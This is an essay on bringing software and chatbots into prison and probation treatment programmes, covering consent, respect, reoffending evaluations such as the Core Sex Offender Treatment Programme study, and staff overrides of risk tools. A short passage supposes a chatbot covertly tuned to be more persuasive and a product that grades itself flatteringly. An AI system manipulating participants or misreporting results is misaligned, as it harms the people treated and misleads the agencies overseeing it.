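Suppose a prisoner has a parole hearing in six months, and the agency offers him a tablet course that starts on Monday or a group course that starts in nine months. He may refuse the tablet course, but then he will have no course to show the parole board, so his signature on the consent form is weak evidence that he wanted the tablet course.

Ligthart, Meynen and Douglas, in *Persuasive Technologies and the Right to Mental Liberty*, ask whether this kind of pressure infringes his rights. They define persuasive technologies as digital tools designed to change what people think or do, typically by informing, prompting and encouraging them. The definition excludes coercion, deception, extreme manipulation such as hypnosis, and direct physical effects on the brain. They define mental liberty as a right against certain kinds of deliberate, non-consensual change to one's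 mind.

Someone who freely agrees to use such a tool gives up part of that right, so there is little to object to, but a prisoner who agrees in order to be released may not have done so. Even a gentle tool can raise this problem, because an agency can force people to use it, as with compulsory anger management classes.

European human rights law does not give a clear answer. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the inner freedom of thought absolutely, but it is unclear whether "thought" covers everything in a person's mind or only weighty convictions. Article 8 protects psychological integrity, which a state may interfere with if it has a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a real need. Ligthart and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how significant the mental change is, what the person causing it intends, and what means they use.

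They think the means a tool uses will matter most, and consider several ways to judge them. One is whether the tool appeals to a person's reason. An app that shows a drinker how much money he has saved does so fairly clearly, while an app that times its messages for when he is easiest to persuade may not. Another is whether the person can resist the tool. The simplest test, whether the tool works through the senses instead of through chemistry, is a poor guide because hypnosis would pass it.

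Ligthart and colleagues' central example is a man convicted of sexual assault who may leave prison on condition that he takes a treatment programme. They imagine an app that changes the same thoughts, for the same purpose and with the same success. The app can reach him in his bedroom at any hour and keep prompting him until he gives in, whereas a tutor might get tired or embarrassed, or see that he is uncomfortable and stop. But both the app and the programme appeal at least partly to his reason, and he could install the app on an old phone and ignore it. They leave open whether the difference in means matters.

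The objection mostly applies to human therapists too. The man is no freer to refuse the therapist than the app, and a therapist who will write a report about him may be harder to resist than a phone he can leave in a drawer. As Ligthart and colleagues observe, people do not normally regard compulsory treatment by staff as a threat to mental liberty, perhaps because they think that offenders have forfeited part of that right or that preventing crime justifies interfering with it. Either justification would also apply to software.

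Consent is therefore a reason to limit pressure in all treatment, but only a weak reason to prefer a person to software. The main remaining difference is software's persistence, and an agency can remove most of it by making the software available only at set hours, capping the number of prompts and letting participants end a session without penalty. The chapter's examples are mostly bracelets, automated phone calls and virtual reality. A chatbot can ask what someone means and respond when he writes that he is upset, so the objection that software lacks two-way communication applies less to chatbots. However, a supplier could tune a chatbot to be more persuasive without the participant or the agency noticing.

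A choice between a person and software would make consent more meaningful, as long as both options start before the hearing.

### Respect

Some people would object to handing treatment over to a chatbot even if it prevented more reoffending than any facilitator, never missed a crisis and had the free consent of everyone who used it. Philosophers such as Antony Duff understand punishment as a kind of communication, in which a community tells an offender that he did wrong and calls on him to respond. A chatbot can produce suitable words, but it does not belong to the community he wronged and has no standing to blame or forgive him. On this view, an offender who has explained himself only to software has not yet had a reply from that community.

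A version of this argument also appears in writing on British probation. In the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026), David Raho examines AI through the ideas of Bill McWilliams, who believed that probation had a moral purpose and depended on relationships. The Council of Europe also has a rule on face-to-face contact, though a rule alone does not show why the contact matters.

The argument from respect does not depend on trial results, so better results from software would not refute it. But it gives little guidance on how much human contact is enough. An automated appointment reminder is not insulting, and it is not obvious where between that reminder and a parole decision a person becomes necessary.

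Nellis (2021), in *Ethical, Strategic and Operational Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "rather dubious" to claim that AI will take over only routine tasks and free professionals for the rest, because so much depends on what counts as routine. The term is vague enough that an agency under financial pressure could reclassify one conversation after another as routine until few were left for staff. It would be safer if, before buying any AI system, the agency listed the conversations that a person must conduct.

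#### Participants who prefer a machine

Some of the people this argument is meant to protect do not want the protection. Jeshua Noel, a prisoner at Farmington Correctional Center in Missouri, phoned the Nova chatbot and described the call for the Prison Journalism Project. He found its advice on handling his feelings "generic but helpful". He gained more from being able to talk a problem through "without judgment", in a place where other prisoners soon hear anything said in confidence. A person who had been on probation went further in written testimony to the Oregon Legislature in 2023. The writer argued that the entire probation could have been served using AI, with a human only if needed, because meetings with an officer consisted of misunderstandings, small talk and saying what the officer needed to hear.

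Two people are too few to show how common this preference is, but interview research suggests why others might share it. *Measuring patient satisfaction with mental health services in correctional settings* describes Swiss interviews with 57 people about prison mental health services, in which satisfaction varied with the therapist's relationship to the justice system. In a small Canadian study covered by the same review, former prisoners disliked that programmes were tied to a system of punishments and rewards. *Ethnically minoritised prisoners’ perceptions of accessing a therapy service in prison* cites earlier research suggesting that racism and a lack of representation may keep people away from therapy.

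These are complaints about power, gossip and prejudice, and a different person might address them as well as a machine could. In another Canadian study in the satisfaction review, members of a prison peer support programme valued getting help from people who weren't staff, although they too worried about privacy. A chatbot may also only seem free of judgement. Noel's call went through the prison phone system, and US prisons commonly record calls, so he may have had less privacy than he felt he did.

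Outside prison, people seem to want both AI and human involvement. Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, found that patients saw potential in these agents but preferred to keep humans involved. Hellerová, Urban and Hamhalterová (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, interviewed five people in Czech aftercare programmes, including addiction aftercare. AI helped them reflect and prepare between sessions, but they had mixed feelings about trusting it, its authenticity and their data.

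No publicly known survey has asked a representative sample of prisoners to choose between a chatbot and a facilitator. An agency could run one cheaply and would learn more by asking about particular topics, since a prisoner might prefer software for practising how to refuse drugs and a person for talking about his children.

There is even less evidence on staff attitudes. In *Probation Quarterly*, the practitioner Andrew Wood considers how AI can support probation work while preserving human judgement, and Jess Lawrence and Victoria Curtis argue that delivering structured programmes remotely can improve access and engagement alongside face-to-face work. The Government Office for Science note cites a global study that attributed prison services' slow progress with digital technology to unsupportive organisational cultures. Staff know what happens in a session and have jobs to lose, so their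 objections deserve to be examined on their merits, though managers might take this finding to mean that reluctant staff are behind the times.

Respect includes taking a participant's preferences seriously. If a man would rather practise alone, it would be odd to force a conversation on him in the name of his dignity. But the agency still has obligations to him, whatever he prefers. When it is about to hold something against him, he should be able to get an answer from a person who can be held responsible for it.

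### Dividing up one programme

If HMPPS wanted to automate parts of the moderate version of Building Choices for the man convicted of assault, the four arguments would support a division like this one.

| Task | Who does it | Argument that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Software, until he misses two sessions in a row | Effectiveness |
| Practice exercises between sessions | Software, or paper if he prefers it | Effectiveness |
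| Disclosure of harm | A staff member, whom the software alerts | Judgement |
| Decision that treatment has failed | A staff member who has met him | Respect |

There is no good reason to think a reminder works better because an officer typed it, and the system replacing OASys already includes automated appointment texts. The consent argument limits how the software may send reminders, perhaps to one message the day before and one on the morning of the session. After two missed sessions, a staff member should speak to the participant, who may have started drinking again or be avoiding someone in the group.

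Practice exercises are close to the use that the government's experts saw good evidence for. The man could rehearse walking away from an insult 20 times on a tablet, which no facilitator has time to supervise, and then tell the group how it went when he tried it on the wing. He should choose which of his answers the facilitator sees. The agency should stop using tablets for practice if a trial finds that people who practise on them take less part in the group or learn less.

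A disclosure of harm needs a person who can find out more. Suppose a prisoner types, "If he's on the landing tomorrow, I'm finishing it." He might mean to end the quarrel or to attack the other man. Software can raise the alarm overnight, when no facilitator is at work, but it should not be able to close the alert. An officer can find out who "he" is, speak to both men and keep them apart. The prisoner can still confide in a machine if he prefers, provided he knows beforehand that a message like this will go to a person.

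The decision that treatment has failed is different, because a machine might make it more effectively than a person. Suppose a man has attended 14 of his 26 sessions and his ratings have not improved. A formula might predict his reoffending more accurately than his facilitator can, and it would treat the next man with the same record in the same way. The agency should let the facilitator see that prediction. But a finding of failure may keep the man in prison longer, so he is owed the reasons and a chance to dispute them. He may say that the wing was locked down on six of the days he missed, or that he could not read the worksheets, and either would be the agency's failure rather than his.

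Whoever decides must therefore hear the participant out and have the power to reach a different conclusion. A manager who signs a printed recommendation without meeting him does not meet this requirement. If he refused the tablet and asked for a facilitator instead, that should not count as a failure.

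## Measuring whether a programme reduced reoffending

A facilitator can judge whether one participant seems to have changed, but an agency also has to know whether its programme changes people in general. A programme's effect on reoffending is the share of participants who reoffended minus the share who would have reoffended without it. If 40 of 100 participants reoffend, and 45 of the same 100 would have done so anyway, the programme reduced the number who reoffended by five. The agency can count the 40 in police records, but because all 100 took the programme, analysts have to estimate the 45 from people who did not take it.

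### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Random assignment, which the @myTabu trial used, is the most reliable method. Suppose 400 eligible prisoners want 200 places. A computer draws 200 names, the other 200 prisoners get the usual regime, and analysts later compare reoffending between the two full groups, including anyone who dropped out. On average, the draw makes the groups similar even in ways nobody recorded, such as how much the prisoners want to change.

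A randomised trial takes years, and some staff think it is wrong to assign treatment by chance. That objection is weaker when places are scarce, because some people will go without treatment however staff allocate the places.

Many evaluations instead use records of people who have already had treatment. Staff selected these people, and they agreed to take part, so they may differ from everyone else. Propensity score matching reduces the differences in four steps:

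1. Analysts list facts recorded before treatment that might affect both who takes the programme and who reoffends, such as age, offence, sentence length and previous convictions.
2. A statistical model uses these facts to estimate each person's chance of taking the programme. This is the propensity score. Of the people with a score of 0.3, about 30% took the programme.
3. Analysts match each treated person with untreated people who have similar scores. They often use several matches and give the closest ones the most weight.
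4. They check that the two groups now look alike on the listed facts, then compare reoffending.

If the list includes everything important, the comparison is almost as good as a random draw. But matching may not balance a factor that is missing from the records. In an invented example, 600 treated and 600 untreated men have identical records, and the programme has no effect. The records don't show that some of the men have a strong sexual interest in children, but staff noticed it when they allocated places. These men reoffend at a rate of 15%, and the others at 5%.

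| Invented example | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men with the unrecorded interest | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders among them (15%) | 45 | 27 |
| Reoffenders among the other men (5%) | 15 | 21 |
| Total reoffenders | 60 of 600 (10%) | 48 of 600 (8%) |

The useless programme appears to have raised reoffending by 2 percentage points. If staff had preferred men without the interest, it would have appeared to reduce reoffending. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

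### The Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme

The 10% and 8% in this example match the results of the best-known evaluation of a British prison programme, the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme. For about 25 years, this was the main accredited course in England and Wales for men in prison for sexual offences. Groups of eight men met for about 180 hours. They worked on thoughts that supported their offending, gave accounts of their offences that agreed with the victims' statements, and did empathy exercises. HMPPS later phased out some of this content as research cast doubt on it.

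The early evidence was encouraging. In 1999 Beech, Fisher and Beckett judged from psychological questionnaires that about two-thirds of the men they studied had improved in at least some of the areas the programme targeted. A 2003 study found that 2.6% of treated men and 2.8% of the comparison group were reconvicted of a sexual offence within two years. For sexual and violent offences combined, the rates were 4.6% and 8.1%.

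*Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) compared 2,562 men who had started the programme with 13,219 who had not, matched on 87 factors. The men left prison between 2002 and 2012 and were followed for an average of 8.2 years. Of the treated men, 10.0% committed a proven sexual reoffence, compared with 8.0% of the matched group. For offences involving indecent images of children, the rates were 4.4% and 2.9%. The two groups had similar reoffending rates on most other measures.

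The gap was 0.2 points after two years, but 2.1 points among the men whom the researchers could follow for seven years. An agency that judged the programme on two-year results would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The main criticism, as in the invented example, is that Mews and colleagues had no direct measure of deviant sexual interests, which may be the best predictor of sexual reoffending. They cite an unpublished study in which the managers who allocated places considered evidence of such interests. Matching on past offences would have removed part of the resulting difference between the groups, but probably not all of it.

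Other differences between the groups could bias the result in either direction. The programme was meant for men who admitted their offences and were willing to take part, but the comparison group included men whether or not they met these conditions. One reader commenting on Russell Webster's blog post about the findings, *The crisis over prison sex offender treatment* (2017), suggested that the comparison group might include innocent men, who would be unlikely to reoffend. Another argued that men who refuse programmes usually reoffend more, so any remaining bias probably favoured the programme. At least 8% of the comparison group had also taken a community version of the treatment, although excluding them made little difference to the result.

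Mews and colleagues calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to change their conclusion. If it raised both the odds of treatment and the odds of reoffending by 48%, the 2-point gap would no longer be statistically significant. In their illustration, this would mean that 9.6% of highly deviant men and 6.7% of the others reoffended, which is a plausible difference. For the data to be consistent with a programme that cut reoffending by 2 points, the factor would have to raise both odds by 122%, which is much less plausible.

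The evidence that the programme did harm is therefore fairly weak, but the evidence against a substantial benefit is stronger, and was reason enough to stop giving each group 180 hours of treatment, whether or not it made anyone worse.

### Five years from first result to publication

Kathryn Hopkins, a senior researcher at the Ministry of Justice, had found a similar pattern in 2012. The most detailed account is the Employment Tribunals' judgment in *Ms K Hopkins v Secretary of State for Justice* (2019), on her claim that the ministry had mistreated her for raising concerns about the programme. The tribunal found that she told managers and a prison service official about the results in spring 2012. BBC News' *Sex offence researcher 'was bullied' by Ministry of Justice* gives the month as February.

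In a report that June, Hopkins and a colleague found no difference in reconviction after two years, but after five years more of the treated men had a new conviction for a sexual offence. They advised some caution about the results and suggested repeating the study with a larger sample or running a randomised trial.

The judgment traces what happened next:

- **May 2012:** A prison service official said that publishing in July would not leave enough time to manage "the internal handling issues". The ministry's director of analysis replied that more testing was very unlikely to change the key findings.
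- **June 2012:** One outside reviewer judged the report publishable with at most minor changes, and another wanted major ones. The second reviewer had written the theoretical paper on which, according to the tribunal, the programme was based.
- **Autumn 2013:** The prison service asked the ministry to stop the project, arguing that matching was the wrong method.
- **January 2014:** Managers required changes to Hopkins's slides that removed her conclusions.
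- **March 2014:** Two ministry analysts approved the quality of an expanded report, but the ministry did not publish it.
- **2015:** An expert group, set up by a new director, decided that analysts should start again with a different design.
- **2017:** The new team finished in March, and the head of the prison service then ended the programme. The ministry published the report on 30 June, after a general election.

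In BBC News' *MoJ used failed sex offender treatment 'unlawfully'*, a ministry spokesperson responded to the criticism by saying that internal and external experts had judged Hopkins's research to be of insufficient quality. The spokesperson added that ending the programme without proper evidence or an alternative would have meant releasing men without treatment. BBC News' *MoJ denies sex offender research 'cover-up'* reported that the ministry also denied a cover-up. The tribunal did not find a cover-up. It decided that Hopkins had received one poor performance rating because she had raised concerns, but that she had brought this claim too late, and it rejected her other claims.

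The extra work improved the study. Hopkins started with 13 matching factors and later used 62, and the final version used 87. The extra work may also have changed the size of the result. According to *Does prison still work?* by the psychologist Peter Pratt, a critic of the ministry, the unpublished 2014 version found that 13.1% of treated men and 5.2% of untreated men reoffended over ten years, a much wider gap than the one the ministry published. The tribunal, however, called the final gap only slightly smaller than the one Hopkins had found.

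According to ministry figures cited by the BBC, 2,861 men started the programme during the five years. If the programme caused the 2-point gap, about 57 more of them committed a sexual reoffence than would have without it. If an unmeasured factor caused the gap, the delay wasted money and years of prisoners' time but did not cause those offences.

An evaluation can be delayed for years without anyone falsifying anything, because each request for one more check can be reasonable and no end point has been agreed. Anand (2017), in *'We must not turn our faces away from the bad'*, wrote for the British Psychological Society's forensic division that it was "troubling to see any research withheld". People who have built careers on a programme, or who must explain its failure to ministers, should not decide when its evaluation is finished.

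This is a good argument for giving staff less discretion over evaluation, but only a partial argument for using software. Software that reran the 2012 analysis every year would have produced results on time, but it would have used the same 13 factors until a person noticed what was missing, and an official could still have withheld the results. Fixing a publication date before anyone saw the results would have done more to prevent the delay.

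### Two later evaluations

Brinn, Preston and colleagues (2023), in *An impact evaluation of the prison-based Thinking Skills Programme (TSP) on reoffending*, found a small benefit from a more general course. The course takes about 38 hours and teaches problem solving, self-control and ways to handle relationships. The study compared 20,293 people who took it between 2010 and 2019 with 375,647 who did not. Within two years of release, 46.5% of the men who took the course had reoffended, compared with 48.2% of similar men who did not take it.

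That difference of 1.7 points means one fewer reoffender for about every 59 men who start. Men who took the programme also committed fewer reoffences on average (1.75 against 2.00). Among women, the reoffending rate differed by almost as much, 1.6 points (42.6% against 44.2%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had 18,555 treated men and only 1,738 treated women, so this result is not evidence that the programme works only for men.

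The Thinking Skills result comes from comparing matched groups, so it has the same weakness as the 2017 sex offender result. Men who take a course may already be a little more determined to stop offending, and a small unrecorded difference like this could produce a 1.7-point gap. Anyone who dismisses the 2017 result because of unmeasured factors should have similar doubts about this one.

The third evaluation found no clear effect on reoffending from Circles of Support and Accountability, in which four to six trained volunteers help a person convicted of sexual offences find housing, work and company, and encourage him to take responsibility for his behaviour. The Ministry of Justice's *Evaluating Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) in England and Wales* (2026) followed 533 men for five years and used 189 variables to match men in Circles with similar men. Of the men in Circles,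 38% reoffended and 33% committed a sexual reoffence, compared with 37% and 32% of the matched men.

With 533 men, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 6 percentage points or more. The 95% confidence interval for each measure runs from 3 fewer reoffenders per 100 men to 5 more, so Circles might still have a worthwhile benefit or do some harm. The ministry rightly warns readers not to say that the study shows "no effect".

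Each programme's result makes sense only beside its own comparison group. The 33% in the Circles study is not directly comparable with the 10% in the 2017 evaluation, because Circles accept men at medium risk or above, and the Circles study counted breaches of sexual offending orders, which the 2017 evaluation left out.

### The Justice Data Lab

The Circles study came from the ministry's Justice Data Lab, which shows how far an agency can standardise such evaluations. Since 2013 this small team has published more than 250 reports on the work of charities and private bodies and on HMPPS's own courses. It does not charge the organisations.

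A programme provider sends a list of participants with their dates of birth and sentence dates, and describes how it chose them. The team links the list to police records, builds a comparison group by propensity score matching, and compares the groups on three measures: whether people reoffended, how often, and how soon. The standard follow-up is one year. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) found this method consistent and rigorous, and confirmed that the team chooses every measure before it runs the tests.

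Software could do most of these steps without a person watching each one, but analysts in the Circles study still had to make some decisions. Men in the comparison group never joined a Circle, so they had no start date from which to count five years. Analysts estimated one for each man from the characteristics of his offences. They also decided which offences counted as sexual, and defined completion as at least nine months in a Circle or a planned earlier ending.

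The provider submitted 921 records, of which 543 remained before matching. The team could not find 140 participants in police records, partly because data protection rules had kept names off the list. Software can report such losses, but a person has to judge whether the missing participants differ from the rest.

The choices were easier to defend because the team had published its proposed methods in a 2024 feasibility study. The 2026 report lists where the analysts departed from them.

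More debatably, the Data Lab does not always correct for the number of tests it runs, whereas the @myTabu researchers did. The Circles report contains 35 tests, so chance alone would produce about two significant results. Three were significant, all about custodial sentences among men who completed the programme. For the Thinking Skills evaluation, ministry methodologists and an expert panel advised against the correction, partly because it could hide interesting results. The correction does carry that risk, but the results it removes may be due to chance. The Office for Statistics Regulation accepted the decision not to correct and asked for a stronger justification.

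The regulator also told the ministry to stop printing providers' comments inside the main reports, because some providers used them to express disappointment or attack the methods. According to its review, the team can do little more for outside programmes than check whether the provider's data look sensible. The team might therefore not notice that a provider had left early dropouts off its list, however good the later statistical analysis was.

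### How many people it takes

To detect a difference between two reoffending rates, an evaluation with equal groups needs roughly this number of people in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 reflects the common standards of a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10% and 8%, the bracketed term is 0.1636 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so each group needs about 3,200 people. Distinguishing 9% from 8% would require about 12,200 per group.

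A larger comparison group reduces the number of treated people needed. If it is five times the size of the treated group, about 2,050 treated people are enough to distinguish a 10% reoffending rate from an 8% rate. Adding untreated people takes little work because the police already hold their records, so a larger comparison group is one of the clearest benefits of automating the evaluation.

If a system follows up 100 people from each month's intake and the true reoffending rate stays at 10%, the monthly figure will usually vary between 4% and 16% by chance. A real improvement to 8% would be hard to distinguish from this variation, and a manager might treat 5% one month as a success and 14% the next as a failure when chance could explain both.

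Those figures would also take at least a year to collect with a one-year follow-up, and the Circles team allowed another six months for cases to pass through the courts. A dashboard that updates every month must therefore rely mainly on proxy outcomes such as questionnaire scores, completion rates and missed appointments. If it tests ten of these each month at the usual 5% significance level, it will produce about six false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

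Monthly data are useful for running a service. A sudden fall in logins may mean that the tablets have stopped working, and staff should not wait two years to find out. But to treat a proxy measure as a sign of lower reoffending, an agency would need evidence that programmes which improve the measure also reduce reoffending. Showing that people with better scores reoffend less is not enough, because they may have been less likely to reoffend before they started the programme.

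### When the system grades itself

A supplier could sell one product that delivers the sessions, scores the participants and reports the results. Even accurate figures from that product could mislead an agency.

Satisfaction is the easiest result to produce. In an Atlas pilot, 100% of the users surveyed reportedly called the tablet platform beneficial. Someone with little else to do may enjoy a course that has no effect on his offending, and a survey at the end misses people who dropped out. People can also value a course that fails by other measures. In *SOTP*, a post from the Cambridge research team COMPEN, Alice Ievins describes a prisoner who was proud of his good assessment on the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme, even after the ministry had published its evaluation of the programme.

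Participants can also learn to produce good scores. Ievins writes that many prisoners saw the programme as a hurdle because their release could depend on it. This gives them a strong reason to work out which answers show empathy and which suggest risk. Software that marks their answers at once and lets them try again will teach them faster. If the supplier adjusts its content to raise average scores, the course may gradually turn into practice for the questionnaire. @myTabu also relied on self-report, but its placebo group answered the same questions, which guarded against this.

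Leaving out dropouts can make a programme with no effect appear to work. In the Circles study, the full group did no better than similar men outside the programme. Of the 315 men who completed it, 103 reoffended, or 33%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 100 reoffenders among the other 218, or 46%, so a supplier could report that completing the programme was associated with a 13-point drop in reoffending. The completers' rate was only 2 points below that of their own comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The completers were probably different from the start, as in @myTabu, and some of the others may have left because they were arrested.

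Arrests and convictions are better evidence than questionnaires, but they depend on what the police and probation officers detect. Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two groups reoffend. If the authorities catch 50% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded rates will be 10% and 8%. Mews and colleagues list unequal detection among the limits of their study.

This problem worsens if the product that delivers treatment also influences supervision. If it recommends fewer checks on its successful participants, officers will catch fewer of them reoffending, and the programme's record will improve. If it sends officers more alerts about its users, the record may get worse even if the treatment works. Analysts should therefore compare how closely officers supervised each group, and give more weight to serious offences that victims are likely to report.

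### Predicting who benefits

A programme with a small average effect might still help some people a great deal and others not at all. Recent machine-learning methods are designed to identify which people benefit. This is different from predicting risk, because the people most likely to reoffend may not be the ones the programme helps. For example, it might lower one man's chance of reoffending from 50% to 40% and leave another's at 80%.

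One widely used method is the causal forest, which the statistician Stefan Wager and the economist Susan Athey published in 2018. It repeatedly divides people by their recorded characteristics, choosing the divisions that produce groups with the most different gaps in outcomes between treated and untreated people. It uses one part of the data to choose the divisions and another to measure the gaps, which reduces the risk of mistaking a chance pattern for a real one.

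These methods need very large samples. In the Thinking Skills evaluation, the programme was associated with a reduction in reoffending of 1.9 percentage points among medium-risk men and 2.5 among high-risk men. Confirming that this 0.6-point difference is real would take about 100,000 treated men in each risk band, even with an unlimited comparison group. Prisons in England and Wales would need decades to record that many starts, even across all accredited programmes. Larger differences would be easier to detect, but there is little sign of them in the results published so far.

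The methods also cannot correct for unmeasured factors. About 9% of the treated men in the 2017 evaluation had gone on to the Extended programme, a further course for higher-risk men. Among the 217 whom the researchers could match, 17.5% committed another sexual offence, compared with 10.0% of similar men. Staff had selected these men partly for deviant interests that the records did not capture, which could explain some or all of the gap. A machine-learning model trained on the records could still estimate that the treatment harmed such men most and recommend withholding it from them.

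An agency could use such a model to propose groups for its next trial. It should not use the model to decide who gets a place until a trial confirms that a group benefits more than others.

### Dividing the work

| Step | Who does it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| List everyone who started | The agency, from its own enrolment records | An outside auditor compares the list with the supplier's |
| Choose outcomes, follow-up and matching factors | Analysts and people who know how staff allocate places | The agency publishes the plan before anyone sees results |
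| Link records, match people and calculate the effect | Software | A second team reruns the code and checks a sample of links |
| Judge what unmeasured factors could have done | Analysts with no stake in the programme | They publish their reasoning with the result |
| Release the result | Software, on a date fixed in the plan | Anyone who delays it must publish the reason |

The people who run a programme should help choose the matching factors, because they know things that are missing from the records. In the sex offender evaluation, they could have explained how managers allocated places. But they should give this advice before the results exist, when nobody can tell which choice will favour the programme.

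An analysis plan fixed in advance can also be wrong. If experts later find a serious flaw, as they believed they had in 2015, the agency should publish the planned analysis with their criticism, and then the corrected version. If it had done this for the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme, officials would have had to defend the programme in public while the second study was under way, and prisoners could have read the early findings before they signed up.

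## Letting staff overrule the system

Even in a programme that lowers reoffending on average, the software will sometimes make mistakes about individuals, such as assigning a participant the wrong risk level, misreporting his progress or raising an alarm over a joke. Agencies usually guard against such errors by letting staff override the system. Most research on overrides concerns risk scores, which have guided decisions about supervision and treatment for decades. Most of those studies found that overrides made the scores less accurate.

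### When overrides make predictions worse

*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) studied the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff had assessed them with a questionnaire that converts criminal history and changeable risk factors into a risk level. Staff overrode that level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

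US federal probation officers showed the same tendency. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under supervision. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards. To measure accuracy, the study paired people who were rearrested within two years with people who were not, and calculated how often the rearrested person had the higher risk level, counting ties as half. Among the people whose levels officers changed, this figure was about 67% for the original levels and 56% after the overrides, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Officers left nine in ten people at their original level, so the loss of accuracy across the whole caseload must have been much smaller.

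The officers' written reasons help explain the result. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides repeated something the score already included, most often a drug problem. An officer who raises a man's level because of drug use that has already raised his score is counting the same fact twice.

In a service that used such levels to allocate Building Choices, raising a man's level needlessly could move him from the moderate version to the high-intensity one. That would add about 63 hours of sessions and make somebody else wait longer for a place. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, also warns that young people may become more criminal if the justice system treats them as a higher risk than they are. His study of juveniles in Ohio found that the original levels predicted reoffending better than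 the adjusted ones, although Cohen and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant.

Overrides can reduce accuracy even when staff are not overly cautious. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which staff lowered the levels of 144 people and raised those of 93, and accuracy among those people fell.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 10% of the bail judges they studied did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it, while the other 90% did worse. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. An agency would gain more from teaching staff to do the same than from telling everyone to trust their instincts.

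### What the prediction studies leave out

These results are a good reason to keep overrides rare, but they do not show that staff should never make them. The studies tested whether risk levels predicted reoffending, not whether people benefited from their treatment. An officer might override the system to find a programme place for a low-risk man who has just lost his job and is asking for help. If he stays out of trouble, a prediction study will count the override as an error, even if the programme helped him.

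Supervision can also change the outcome that the score is meant to predict. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 men a 20% chance of rearrest. Their officers know that the men have all moved back in with old accomplices, and correctly put the chance at 35%. The officers raise the men's risk level and see them every week, and police rearrest only 20. A researcher would find a 20% rearrest rate among men labelled high risk and conclude that the officers had overestimated the risk, even though they had kept 15 men from being rearrested.

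Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation for their results because people with overrides had an overall rearrest rate of 15.0% whether they were sorted by original or adjusted level. But both sortings include the same people, so the overall rate has to be the same and cannot show whether closer supervision prevented any arrests.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines whether overrides affected rearrest among people on parole in Georgia. The state's tool scores people from 1 to 10, and the recommended supervision becomes stricter at 6 and again at 9. The study covered 8,352 people with scores next to these thresholds. Those whom officers moved to stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years than those whose officers followed the tool. If the overrides caused the difference, officers prevented one person's rearrest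 for every 13 to 19 people they moved to stricter supervision. Moving people to less strict supervision made no significant difference, which is useful for agencies short of staff to know.

The Georgia estimate is less reliable than it looks. Assamidanov and Powell say that the department assigned officers to parolees at random, but officers still chose whom to override. The people they moved up were slightly older than those left at the recommended level and had fewer past arrests for drugs and felonies, differences that usually go with less reoffending. The estimated effect shrank from 8 points to 5 as the researchers adjusted for more of these differences, and others may remain. Powell also worked for the department that supervised these people. The paper is a reason to test whether upward overrides help, but its evidence is not strong enough to justify encouraging more of them.

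Staff may also be trying to prevent a different offence from the one researchers counted. In *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012), 44.1% of people convicted of sexual offences committed some new offence, but only 3.7% committed a new sexual one. An officer worried about the rarer and more serious offence might reasonably accept many false alarms. Orton's master's thesis on the Ontario data, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), gives this idea slight support. Among people convicted of violent or sexual offences, the adjusted levels predicted sexual reoffending somewhat better than the unadjusted ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

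This does not justify a blanket rule. US federal policy let officers raise people's risk level because they had been convicted of a sexual offence, and officers moved 93% of the people they raised for this reason to the highest level. When nearly everyone has the same level, staff can't use it to decide whom to see first. An agency that worries about sexual reoffending should use a tool that predicts it, as HMPPS does when it selects people for Building Choices. Discretionary overrides, in which officers judged the individual case, reduced accuracy much less in the federal study (from 67% to 63%).

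A tool can also be systematically wrong about a group. Suppose a score counts missed appointments, and one rural office is served by a single bus a day. Officers there would be right to lower many people's levels, and punishing them for overriding the score so often would leave the error in place. The agency would do better to change how the tool counts missed appointments, because otherwise each new person's level depends on whether their officer knows about the bus.

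### When staff almost never disagree

RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009, shows the opposite danger. In the full version, staff rate a prisoner on 43 factors, and the software returns a low, medium or high risk. The result informs decisions about parole, temporary leave and rehabilitation. About 100 validators decide whether to accept it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports a Catalan official's estimate, from around 2021, that validators agreed with the software in at least 95% of cases. No published log of RisCanvi overrides is known.

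Such a high level of agreement would be reassuring if RisCanvi were accurate. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested it on 1,881 releases in 2019. Within five years, 29% of the people released had committed a crime that returned them to prison, and RisCanvi had failed to identify 84% of those who returned. Its predictions were right 71.5% of the time, about as often as if it had predicted that nobody would return.

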